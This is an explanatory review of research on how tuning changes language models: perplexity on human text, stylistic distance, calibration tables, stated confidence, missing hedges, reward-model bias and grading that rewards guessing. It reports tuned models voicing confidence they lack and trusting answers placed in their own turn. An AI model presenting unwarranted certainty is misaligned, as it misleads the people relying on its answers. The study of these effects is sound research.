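The best clues are in an older study of reading, *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023). It reported perplexities on two collections of English text for tuned models with different training histories. The perplexities exclude the first word of each sentence, where a chat model tends to predict phrases such as "Sure, here is my answer".

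| Comparison | Training that differs | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, base to tuned (2 sizes) | SFT | 14–34% |
| Llama 2, base to Chat (3 sizes) | SFT and RLHF | 35–101% |
| GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002 to 003 | RLHF | 15–16% |

So SFT alone can raise perplexity, and preference tuning probably adds to it. Neither conclusion is very secure. Falcon and Llama 2 differ in many ways besides their tuning. The two GPT-3.5 models come closest to a before-and-after test of RLHF, but the SFT model had a lower perplexity than the GPT-3 base model in the same study, so the three may not share a starting point. None of these studies measured one model's perplexity on ordinary text at successive checkpoints through SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. That experiment would be fairly inexpensive to run on Olmo 3's public checkpoints.

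Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can also narrow the range of a model's outputs. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracked perplexity during such training on mathematics problems. The model increasingly produced solutions to which the base model already assigned high probability, and it assigned lower probability to the base model's own solutions, including correct ones. Perplexity was measured on the model's own reasoning, so the result supports the finding about concentration more than the one about human text.

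### Distance from human writing

A perplexity test scores a model on text it did not write. Another approach is to have the model generate text and compare it with human writing.

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base and tuned models continue human-written openings from scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. The continuations were about as long as the originals. The researchers then measured the length of the stretches that also appear word for word in a huge collection of text from before 2023. In all five genres, the human continuations overlapped most with this collection, followed by the base models' and then the tuned models'.

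AI-writing detectors separated the tuned models from the base models far more sharply. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. These rates reflect how recognizable the chat style is more than how far the texts are from human writing, since the makers of detectors presumably train them largely on text from chat models. Anand and colleagues had also removed degenerate base-model outputs before testing, so the base models' texts were better than a random sample.

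Linguistic comparisons also show tuned models departing from human text. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, placed texts on six dimensions of style and found that the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human writing overall. An instruction-tuned model failed completely on some texts, writing in much the same style where the human originals varied. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes the texts behind the benchmark, reports that the models did better in English than in Czech. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), seven tuned models wrote in five registers, or kinds of language, and none matched the human mix of linguistic features, even with three human samples in the prompt.

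Base models also differ from human writers on some measures. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models, some base and some tuned, with human text on 24 features. Every model differed from the human text by more than 10% on at least 15 features, and all 13 overused "However" at the start of a sentence. Post-training therefore can't be the only source of an artificial style, though it did not reduce the differences.

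Whether the tuned or base model does better can depend on the measure. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) found that, in all eight pairs it tested, the tuned model's reply was closer in meaning to the preceding text than the base model's. But after allowing for how much sentence structure each reply contained, the base models were more likely to reuse the structures they had just seen. Kang and colleagues found that base models' Reddit comments were much closer to people's, as a set, than the tuned models' were. In the booking conversations, however, the tuned Qwen2.5 14B scored slightly better than its base model on the same measure (0.75 against 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match). Its perplexity on the human turns was still four times its base model's, so a model can write turns that resemble people's as a set and still be poor at predicting what a particular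 person will say next.

### Predicting how people read and choose

People take longer to read words that are hard to predict, so a language model's probabilities can help forecast reading times. Kuribayashi and colleagues measured how much they help, and the results are less one-sided than the perplexities. With the simplest predictor, the negative log probability of each word, the tuned model forecast reading times better than the base model in 8 of 14 comparisons.

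Among base models, those with higher perplexity predict human reading times better, probably because the strongest models assign high probability to words that still slow people down. Tuned models have higher perplexity, so this trend should have made them better predictors, but in 32 of 34 results they did worse than base models of equal perplexity. Those results come from only seven tuned models, so they amount to far fewer than 34 independent tests.

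Two other early studies also found little or no benefit from instruction tuning. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) reported that it generally did not improve how well models matched human reading times. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) found that the attention patterns of Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA, resembled those of human readers slightly less than LLaMA's did.

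The newest evidence comes from a much larger study of people's choices. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people pressed a key to say whether a string such as "seaplane" or "bunkpunk" was an English word. The researchers measured each model's log loss on the participants' responses. Across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, the base model had a lower loss than its tuned version in almost every pair.

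The average difference between tuned models and their bases was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. The gap was widest in experiments on language and on reasoning. People make systematic mistakes in reasoning tasks, and training a model to answer correctly would discourage it from predicting those mistakes.

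Sharper probabilities can't explain all of this. Binz and colleagues found that the models' top answers matched people's choices less often after tuning, whereas sharpening alone would have left those answers unchanged.

They also tested Centaur, a model already trained further on human responses from an earlier, smaller version of the dataset. It predicted people better by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments outside its training data. Further training can evidently bring a model closer to human behavior when that behavior is the training target.

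## What happens to the probabilities a model gives its answers?

Base models are usually well calibrated when they answer factual questions directly, while tuned models are usually overconfident. Researchers have found this in many models and with several ways of measuring confidence, so it is the best-supported drawback of tuning. But the effect ranges from slight to severe, and the evidence conflicts on how much of it comes from SFT and how much from preference tuning.

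### The GPT-4 result

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known with a pair of plots. They compare the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the four options on a subset of MMLU with how often the options were correct. Before post-training, the two matched almost perfectly, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074.

These figures count all four options. If the error comes mainly from too much probability on the chosen option, confidence would exceed accuracy by about 0.15 for the chosen answers alone.

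After preference tuning, GPT-4's probabilities were a worse guide to when it was right, but it probably hadn't lost knowledge. OpenAI gave the base and tuned versions the multiple-choice parts of exams written for people, and on average they did equally well.

The plots give little evidence about the cause. The second is labeled "ppo", for proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. There is no plot for the model after SFT alone, and OpenAI withheld the details of how it trained the model. In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still cited the GPT-4 report as their source when they wrote that tuning hurts calibration even when accuracy improves.

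Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, studied how base models become calibrated. They used Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. When predicting the next token at a random point in a text, even the smallest model had an ECE below 0.1. A mid-sized model became well calibrated early in training and stayed that way as its accuracy kept rising.

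All the Pythia models did barely better than guessing on MMLU. The larger ones still had lower expected calibration error (ECE) because they gave their answers lower probabilities.

### Multiple-choice tests on later models

The GPT-4 result also holds in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU, using the probabilities of the answer letters. The tuned models in this table were prompted with their normal chat template.

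| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Accuracy improved in every pair, but ECE and the Brier score both got worse. They worsened less in the larger model of each family, though three families are too few to establish a rule.

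The most extreme case is Gemma 3 4B. After tuning, its ECE of 0.42 matched its error rate to two decimal places, as it would if the model were completely certain of every answer. Its probabilities carried almost no information about which answers were right. (The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, but on that version such a model would score only about 0.21. The figures in the table therefore look like ECE for the chosen answer, and they are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 0.074.)

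Some of the overconfidence depends on whether the answer appears to be the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave tuned models a question and a proposed answer, placed in either the user's turn or the model's, and asked whether the answer was correct. On average, the models gave "True" a probability 16 percentage points higher when the same answer appeared in their own turn. The difference ranged from 7 points for Qwen3 30B to 31 for Gemma 3 4B.

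Xiao and colleagues tested four other tuned models on 2,000 questions from a medical test, a science test and MMLU. They also used 2,000 easier science questions from ARC-Challenge.

| Tuned model | ECE, mixed test | Error rate, mixed test | ECE, ARC | Error rate, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.20 | 38% | 0.12 | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 37% | 0.13 | 24% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.16 | 38% | 0.13 | 34% |
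| Vicuna 7B | 0.14 | 57% | 0.09 | 48% |

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.20 is serious. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, Tulu's average confidence in the mixed test was about 82%, but it got 62% of the questions right.

Tulu and Mistral had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) on ARC, mostly because they made fewer mistakes there. On both tests, their ECE was a little over half of their error rate, so they had moved about halfway to complete certainty. A developer who tested only on easy questions could therefore miss most of a model's overconfidence.

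Xiao and colleagues chose these four models partly because they were notably miscalibrated, and left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B, which showed decent calibration in their tests. The range of 0.14 to 0.20 therefore indicates how bad miscalibration can get in models of this size, not what is typical. Vicuna is a doubtful example of preference tuning. The paper lists it as an RLHF model, but its developers describe only SFT on conversations that users had shared. The other three models went through DPO.

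*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found an exception to the general pattern. It tested three models that answer questions about images, before and after fine-tuning, on seven sets of questions. Calibration improved more often than it got worse. This is weaker evidence against the general pattern because two of the models were versions of LLaVA, which its developers built on Vicuna, a language model that had already been through chat tuning before the first measurement.

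### Open-ended questions

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. In the largest test on open-ended questions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They measured confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers that agreed in meaning.

Two of the four question sets covered math. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct contains mostly competition-level problems. The other two were TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and SimpleQA, which contains factual questions that its makers selected to be hard for OpenAI's models. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning, and every prompt included five worked examples in the required style.

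Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four question sets, including the mathematical ones, when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Which of the two they used made no important difference. This is surprising because pretraining only trains a model to predict tokens, and doesn't explicitly train it to have the right level of agreement among differently worded answers.

Model size didn't matter much either. Base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Zhu and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated, but they measured the probabilities of single tokens, so both results can be right.

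Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. Suppose a tuned model gives the same answer in 45 of 50 samples, but on questions where it is this consistent, its most common answer is right only 60% of the time. Anyone who checks an answer by asking the question several times will get false reassurance, because the model repeats its mistakes.

Good calibration in base models has limits, because their probabilities reflect the text they learned from, which can be wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test calibration on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, but say they would not be surprised if it were poor. OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 on this benchmark, and that RLHF improved its accuracy greatly. These results measure accuracy rather than calibration, but they suggest that a base model's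 confidence is least trustworthy where many people have written the same false thing.

### SFT or preference tuning?

Four studies compared versions of a model from different stages of training, and they do not agree.

The clearest evidence that preference tuning harms calibration comes from models based on Mistral 7B. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the base model, a version after SFT (Zephyr SFT) and a version after SFT and DPO (Zephyr DPO). The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. They had predicted that SFT could preserve calibration because it uses log loss, a proper loss, while DPO does not. The comparison isolates the effect of DPO well because it keeps the base model and SFT stage fixed, but it covers only one model family.

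Xiao and colleagues also tracked Llama 3.1 Tulu from pretraining through SFT to DPO. They attribute its overconfidence to the preference stage. They think the model learns to heavily favor one response during that stage, and then does the same with the options of a multiple-choice question.

Zhu and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion. They tuned LLaMA 7B, an early base model from Meta, on two sets of instructions and answers, Alpaca and OpenAssistant. A GPT model generated Alpaca's 52,000 examples from 175 human-written tasks. Thousands of volunteers contributed the OpenAssistant data, which was much more varied. The researchers used samples of equal size from each set to keep the comparison fair.

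Supervised fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, most of all with the Alpaca dataset, and calibration worsened with each of three passes through the data. After one pass through OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but further passes reversed the gain. When Zhu and colleagues applied RLHF to the model already tuned on Alpaca, calibration did not get significantly worse.

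That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. To save computing power, the researchers ran RLHF with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of additional ones. In the same study, SFT with LoRA harmed calibration much less than ordinary SFT, so the RLHF stage may have looked harmless because LoRA limited how much the model could change. The starting model was also already poorly calibrated, so RLHF had less calibration to damage. In addition, the preference judgments came from GPT-4 rather than from people.

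Their finding about SFT is harder to dismiss. Log loss rewards accurate probabilities on text like the training data, but a model that sees the same few thousand examples three times can become too sure of them. Nakkiran and colleagues make a similar point about image classifiers, which developers often keep training after the loss on unseen images has begun to rise. So a proper loss is not enough to protect calibration. Long SFT on repetitive data does much more harm than a short period on varied data, which may do little.

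In the most recent comparison, calibration worsened at every stage. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the OLMo 2 7B checkpoints on TriviaQA and found an ECE of 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. When the base model scored the final model's answers, the ECE was only 0.027. If the base model's ECE on its own answers is similar, about three-quarters of the total increase occurred during SFT.

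However, Tan and colleagues measured confidence by averaging the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which mixes confidence in the fact with confidence in the wording. Suppose a model answers "The capital of France is Paris" and gives "Paris" a probability of 40%. If it gives each of the five earlier words 99%, its average is 89%. If it gives them 60% each, the average is 57%, even though the model is just as unsure about Paris. SFT teaches a model to answer in a consistent format, so it could raise this average without changing how sure the model is of any fact.

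Another result in the same paper supports this concern. Tan and colleagues also sampled several answers, grouped them by meaning and measured how widely the answers spread across the groups. With this signal, the ECE was highest after SFT, at 0.258, and fell to 0.197 after DPO and 0.191 after the final stage. These figures are hard to interpret as calibration errors because the signal is a rescaled entropy, not a true probability. But the apparent effect of DPO changes direction depending on which signal is used.

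The Mistral comparison is the best evidence here that preference tuning harms calibration separately from SFT, because sampling whole answers avoids the problem with wording. The results from Zhu and colleagues are good evidence that SFT can also harm calibration, at least with repetitive data and several training passes. How much each stage contributes in a typical modern model is still unclear. Applying the method of Nakkiran and colleagues to each of the OLMo checkpoints would test this directly.

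Increasing model size seems to reduce miscalibration without eliminating it. Tan and colleagues measured confidence as the average token probability and found that the expected calibration error of tuned Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA fell from 0.34 at 7 billion parameters to 0.21 at 72 billion. Part of that fall may reflect the larger models' higher accuracy.

### Reasoning breaks calibration in base models too

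Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident on both mathematical question sets when they reasoned step by step before answering. The same models were well calibrated on the same kinds of problems when they had to answer immediately, so the underconfidence comes from the reasoning and not the subject.

Part of this comes from scoring only the most common answer. On GSM8K, that answer was almost always right when the model reasoned first, even when a good share of the samples gave a different answer.

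The researchers expected good calibration only where a model can tell, from the question alone, how likely it is to give each possible answer, and they also tested this explanation. A model can plausibly do this when asked to name a capital city, but in a long calculation it normally has to do the work before the answer is settled.

To measure this, the researchers trained small LoRA adapters for five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each adapter had to read a GSM8K problem and, without working through the steps, predict the distribution of final answers the model would give, whether or not those answers were correct. The better an adapter did this, the better calibrated its base model was. The correlation fits the researchers' explanation, although it comes from one model family and one set of problems.

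Tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder competition problems, where their samples agreed on wrong answers too often. Tuning therefore doesn't always make models overconfident. None of the configurations was underconfident on trivia and other factual questions.

For direct answers, the base model is a well-calibrated standard, and any large departure from it counts as damage. The base model can't serve as a standard for long mathematical reasoning because it is itself miscalibrated there, so if a tuned model is underconfident, tuning may not be the reason. This exception has become more important as models that reason before answering have become common.

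### Sensitivity to phrasing

A model's confidence should depend on what a question means, not on how it is worded. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its tuned Chat version. They took 1,000 factual questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and sampled 12 answers to each question. In one condition, all 12 answered the same wording. In another, the researchers wrote six paraphrases of the question and sampled two answers to each paraphrase.

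Cox and colleagues measured uncertainty by how far apart the answers were in meaning, then checked how well that measure separated right answers from wrong ones. They call the result calibration, but the score is AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Questions | Phrasings | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1 | 0.875 | 0.792 |
| TriviaQA | 6 | 0.881 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
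| Natural Questions | 6 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

With a single phrasing, the Chat model's uncertainty was a clearly worse guide to its mistakes than the base model's was to its own. Using six phrasings closed about half of this gap on both question sets, while the base model gained almost nothing.

Cox and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in the answers came from the phrasing, and found that both models were sensitive to it, the Chat model somewhat more so. Phrasing's estimated share of the variation was 34% for the base model and 38% for Chat on TriviaQA, and 26% and 32% on Natural Questions. With two phrasings and six answers to each, chance alone would produce a share of about 17%.

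The comparison covers one pair of models from 2023, and the sampling method may have put the Chat model at a disadvantage. Cox and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens probabilities. At that setting, a tuned model whose probabilities are already concentrated will often give 12 nearly identical answers, which leaves little variation for estimating its uncertainty. Paraphrasing would then help partly by restoring some variation. Repeating the test at a temperature of 1 would help separate this effect from a real difference in how the two models respond to wording.

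## Is the confidence that a tuned model states in words reliable?

Most chatbot users never see token probabilities, only wording such as "probably" or a stated percentage, which is a weak guide to whether the answer is right. In 2023, percentages stated by the leading chat models were often better calibrated than the agreement among their sampled answers. In newer tests, mostly of smaller models, the agreement among sampled answers tends to be better calibrated.

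### The 2023 result

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked five tuned models for an answer and the probability that it was correct. The questions came from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Many tuned models gave no access to token probabilities, so the researchers drew ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the comparison. These are the ECE values for two of the question sets:

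| Tuned model | TriviaQA, samples | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, samples | SciQ, stated | SciQ, stated with four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

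Across all three question sets, the stated probability had the lower error in 12 of 15 comparisons. Tian and colleagues report that it often halved ECE, but with one guess per question, it did so only on TriviaQA. On SciQ, halving ECE required asking for four guesses with a probability for each and keeping the most probable one. Psychologists use a similar exercise to make people less overconfident. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's error fell from 0.445 to 0.350 with one guess and to 0.198 with four, which is still high.

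Stated confidence did not always separate right answers from wrong ones better than confidence estimated from samples did. After the researchers recalibrated both, GPT-4's Brier score (lower is better) on TriviaQA was 0.084 for stated confidence and 0.077 for samples. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence was clearly better, at 0.227 against 0.362.

A tuned model's stated confidence can be well calibrated even if tuning has damaged the calibration of its token probabilities, because the percentage it writes need not match the probabilities behind its answer. Suppose a tuned model gives the same answer in all ten samples on each of 100 questions, and 80 of those answers are right. Its sampled confidence is 100%, so the ECE is 0.20. If it also writes "80%" every time, its stated confidence has an ECE of 0, though readers can't use that percentage to tell which 20 answers are wrong.

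The study compared two signals within tuned models, one of which was already poor. It didn't measure base models' stated confidence, so it can't show that tuning improved it.

### Newer tests

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three multiple-choice tests: ARC-Easy, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Each model picked the option it gave the highest likelihood, then stated a probability that its choice was correct.

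Average stated confidence rose after tuning in all nine comparisons. On ARC-Easy, Llama's average rose from 49% to 90%, while its accuracy stayed at 82%. Across the three tests, the tuned Llama's average stated confidence was between 90% and 92%, while its accuracy ranged from 68% to 82%. Mistral's results were similar. Qwen was an exception. Even after tuning, its average stated confidence on CommonsenseQA was only 39%, although its accuracy was 83%.

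Stating higher confidence often improved calibration, because the base models had mostly stated too little confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence fell in six of the nine comparisons, even though the ECE of the option likelihoods rose in all nine. But the tuned models' likelihoods were still better calibrated than their stated confidence, with a lower ECE in eight cases and a tie in the ninth.

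That reverses the 2023 ranking, perhaps partly because the models are far smaller than GPT-4. The prompt probably matters as well. Proskurina and colleagues asked for the answer first and the confidence afterwards. When Tian and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT on SciQ, using a single guess, the ECE was 0.340, worse than the 0.256 from samples. Kim and Kang also found that changing the prompt can reverse the ranking. By September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense were describing stated confidence as only sometimes better calibrated than raw probabilities.

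Stated confidence was less reliable in a more demanding test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who asked models for a percentage on every option of each MMLU question, including the three wrong ones. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.39 for six base models and 0.61 for their tuned versions in the normal chat format. Each tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0.08 if the test covers only the answers it chose and 82% of them are right. If the test covers all four options, only a quarter of them are right and the ECE is 0.65. High stated confidence hurts calibration mostly where the model is wrong.

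Proskurina and colleagues also sampled five explanations per question from each model and measured how much their wording overlapped. The five explanations became more alike after tuning in all nine comparisons, but the share of distinct word pairs within a single explanation fell in six cases and rose in three. Some of the extra similarity came from changes in the chosen answer or in length. When the researchers kept only CommonsenseQA questions on which both versions chose the same answer, and matched the explanations' lengths, Llama's loss of variety shrank from 0.041 to 0.012 and Mistral's from 0.088 to 0.069.

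So five similar explanations from a tuned model are weaker evidence than they appear. The changes in word variety did not consistently accompany changes in calibration, though, so repetitive wording is a poor sign of overconfidence.

### Hedges that nobody asked for

Few users ask a model for a percentage. They rely on the hedges in its answers, but models seldom hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in only 25% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones, so hedging barely distinguished the two (AUROC 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). When a question left out something essential, the models stated an assumption or mentioned the gap before answering in only 27 of 471 attempts.

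People read the absence of a hedge as confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked them to choose between relying on the answer and looking it up. Participants relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time both when the opening was emphatic ("I'm certain it's") and when it was plain, but looked it up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged.

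In a version of the game that gave feedback after each round, five confident mistakes by the AI early on had a lasting effect. In the later rounds, when the AI's wording was well calibrated again, participants who had seen those mistakes averaged 86%, while those who had instead seen five needlessly hedged right answers averaged 98%.

Explicit instructions to express certainty help a little. Zhou and colleagues gave nine models from 2023 such instructions on MMLU questions. Answers with emphatic wording were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers. But a 47% error rate is still very high for answers that include words like "I'm confident".

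### How reward models treat doubt

Zhou and colleagues traced the shortage of hedges to RLHF. The base and SFT versions of GPT-3 used more hedges than emphatic phrases, but the RLHF version did the opposite. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and tuned versions, though that comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT.

They then scored replies to questions about capital cities with a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The replies used 30 common phrasings, such as "I think it's". Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged replies corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a person would prefer the plain one.

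People's preferences were much milder than the reward model's. In the datasets used to train it, hedges appeared in 4.5% of the preferred texts and 5.0% of the rejected ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts. The raters therefore had a small bias against doubt and did not favor emphasis, and the reward model's penalty on these short replies seems to greatly exaggerate that bias. The scores come from only one reward model and one kind of question, so their exact values matter less than their order.

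In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of preference tuning more cleanly by comparing two preference-tuned models, one trained with PPO and one with DPO, with their own SFT versions. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA. The SFT models used a wide range of ratings, while the preference-tuned models mostly used the highest ones.

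To find out why, the researchers took pairs of preferred and rejected answers and added a confidence rating to each answer. When two answers were identical except for the rating, the reward models consistently favored the one rated 7 to 10 over the one rated 0 to 3. This is sensible for good answers, but the models did the same with rejected answers, where high confidence should have counted against the answer. The models also became much worse at picking the better answer in a pair when the rejected answer had the high rating and the preferred answer had the low one.

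This bias probably contributes to overconfidence, but it can't fully explain it. When Leng and colleagues ran ordinary PPO on prompts that did not ask for confidence ratings, stated confidence still became less well calibrated than after SFT. Responses in that run would rarely have included a rating for the reward model to favor. A general preference for assured answers, like the one Zhou and colleagues measured, may have carried over to the ratings. Leng and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining the reward model to favor high ratings only on the better answers, which is good evidence that the reward affects calibration.

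### Trust in its own answers

The confidence that tuned models state in words is also higher when an answer appears in their own turn of the conversation than when the same answer appears in the user's. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, stated percentages were on average 18 points higher for answers in the model's own turn. When the models chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high", the difference was equivalent to 27 points.

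The two differences also appeared in GPT-5.2, at 11 and 22 points, so the effect isn't limited to small open models. They also appeared outside multiple choice, though they were usually smaller, on grade-school mathematics, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options.

Flattery of the user would instead make the model more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer's appearance in its own turn as evidence that the answer is right, as if it would have given only an answer it had high confidence in. Some extra confidence would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, since its choices are right far more often than a random option. But in this experiment the researchers placed each of the four options in the model's turn, so an answer's appearance there was not evidence that it was right.

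The model's confidence in the four options should total 100%. When the answer was in the model's own turn, the total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered the total to between 135% and 243%, so it removed only part of the overconfidence.

### Guessing and abstaining

The clearest way for a model to express doubt is to decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of grading models discourages this. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

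Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right is then worth 0.2 points on average, and one that is 60% likely to be right is worth −0.6, so the model should abstain.

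Kalai and colleagues also show why good calibration in a base model doesn't prevent false statements. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" can avoid those errors. In this respect, post-training can make a model more reliable by moving it away from the distribution of its training text.

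The argument about scoring is simple and correct, but it doesn't show how much benchmarks influence developers. The incentive is more direct in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The reward there often follows the same scoring rule, and when it does, a lucky guess changes the model's parameters as well as its leaderboard rank.

Some tests do penalize guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, even the best models scored slightly above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current results, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67, although the firm has since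 removed the questions that had become too easy.

The firm also reports a "hallucination rate". It takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. The lowest rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 11% for Carbon at high effort and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%.

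The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines, so a model can have a low rate without being accurate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, but a hallucination rate of about 57%. Its net score of 67 implies that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, out of the 21% it doesn't get right. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

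Leaderboards have started to give some credit for abstaining. In the latest version of its overall index, Artificial Analysis (2026) weights accuracy on these questions at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5%.

None of the published AA-Omniscience figures cited here comes from a base model. The wide differences between leading models suggest that developers' training choices have a large effect on guessing, but they can't show how much of that effect comes from preference tuning. Raising the effort setting alone increased Gemini 4 Carbon's rate from 4% to 11%, so some of the variation doesn't come from training.

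## Do chat-tuned models break the rules of board games more often?

Some chat-tuned models do break the rules more often, but nobody has shown that preference tuning is the reason. In the best-known test, from 2023, two of OpenAI's chat models made illegal chess moves much more often than a third OpenAI model that only continues text. But the third model was also instruction-tuned, and it received its games in a different format. Later experiments suggest that the format explains part of the gap, though probably not all of it. In tests from 2025, models that reason before they answer failed much less often than other chat models, despite having had extra post-training.

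Nearly all the evidence on this question comes from chess. Illegal moves are easy to count in chess, whereas a game that calls for random play tests a model's distribution of moves. Players also publish their games as text in Portable Game Notation (PGN). A PGN record starts with a header that gives the players, their ratings and the result, followed by numbered moves such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6". A tester can give a language model an unfinished record and take whatever it predicts next as its move.

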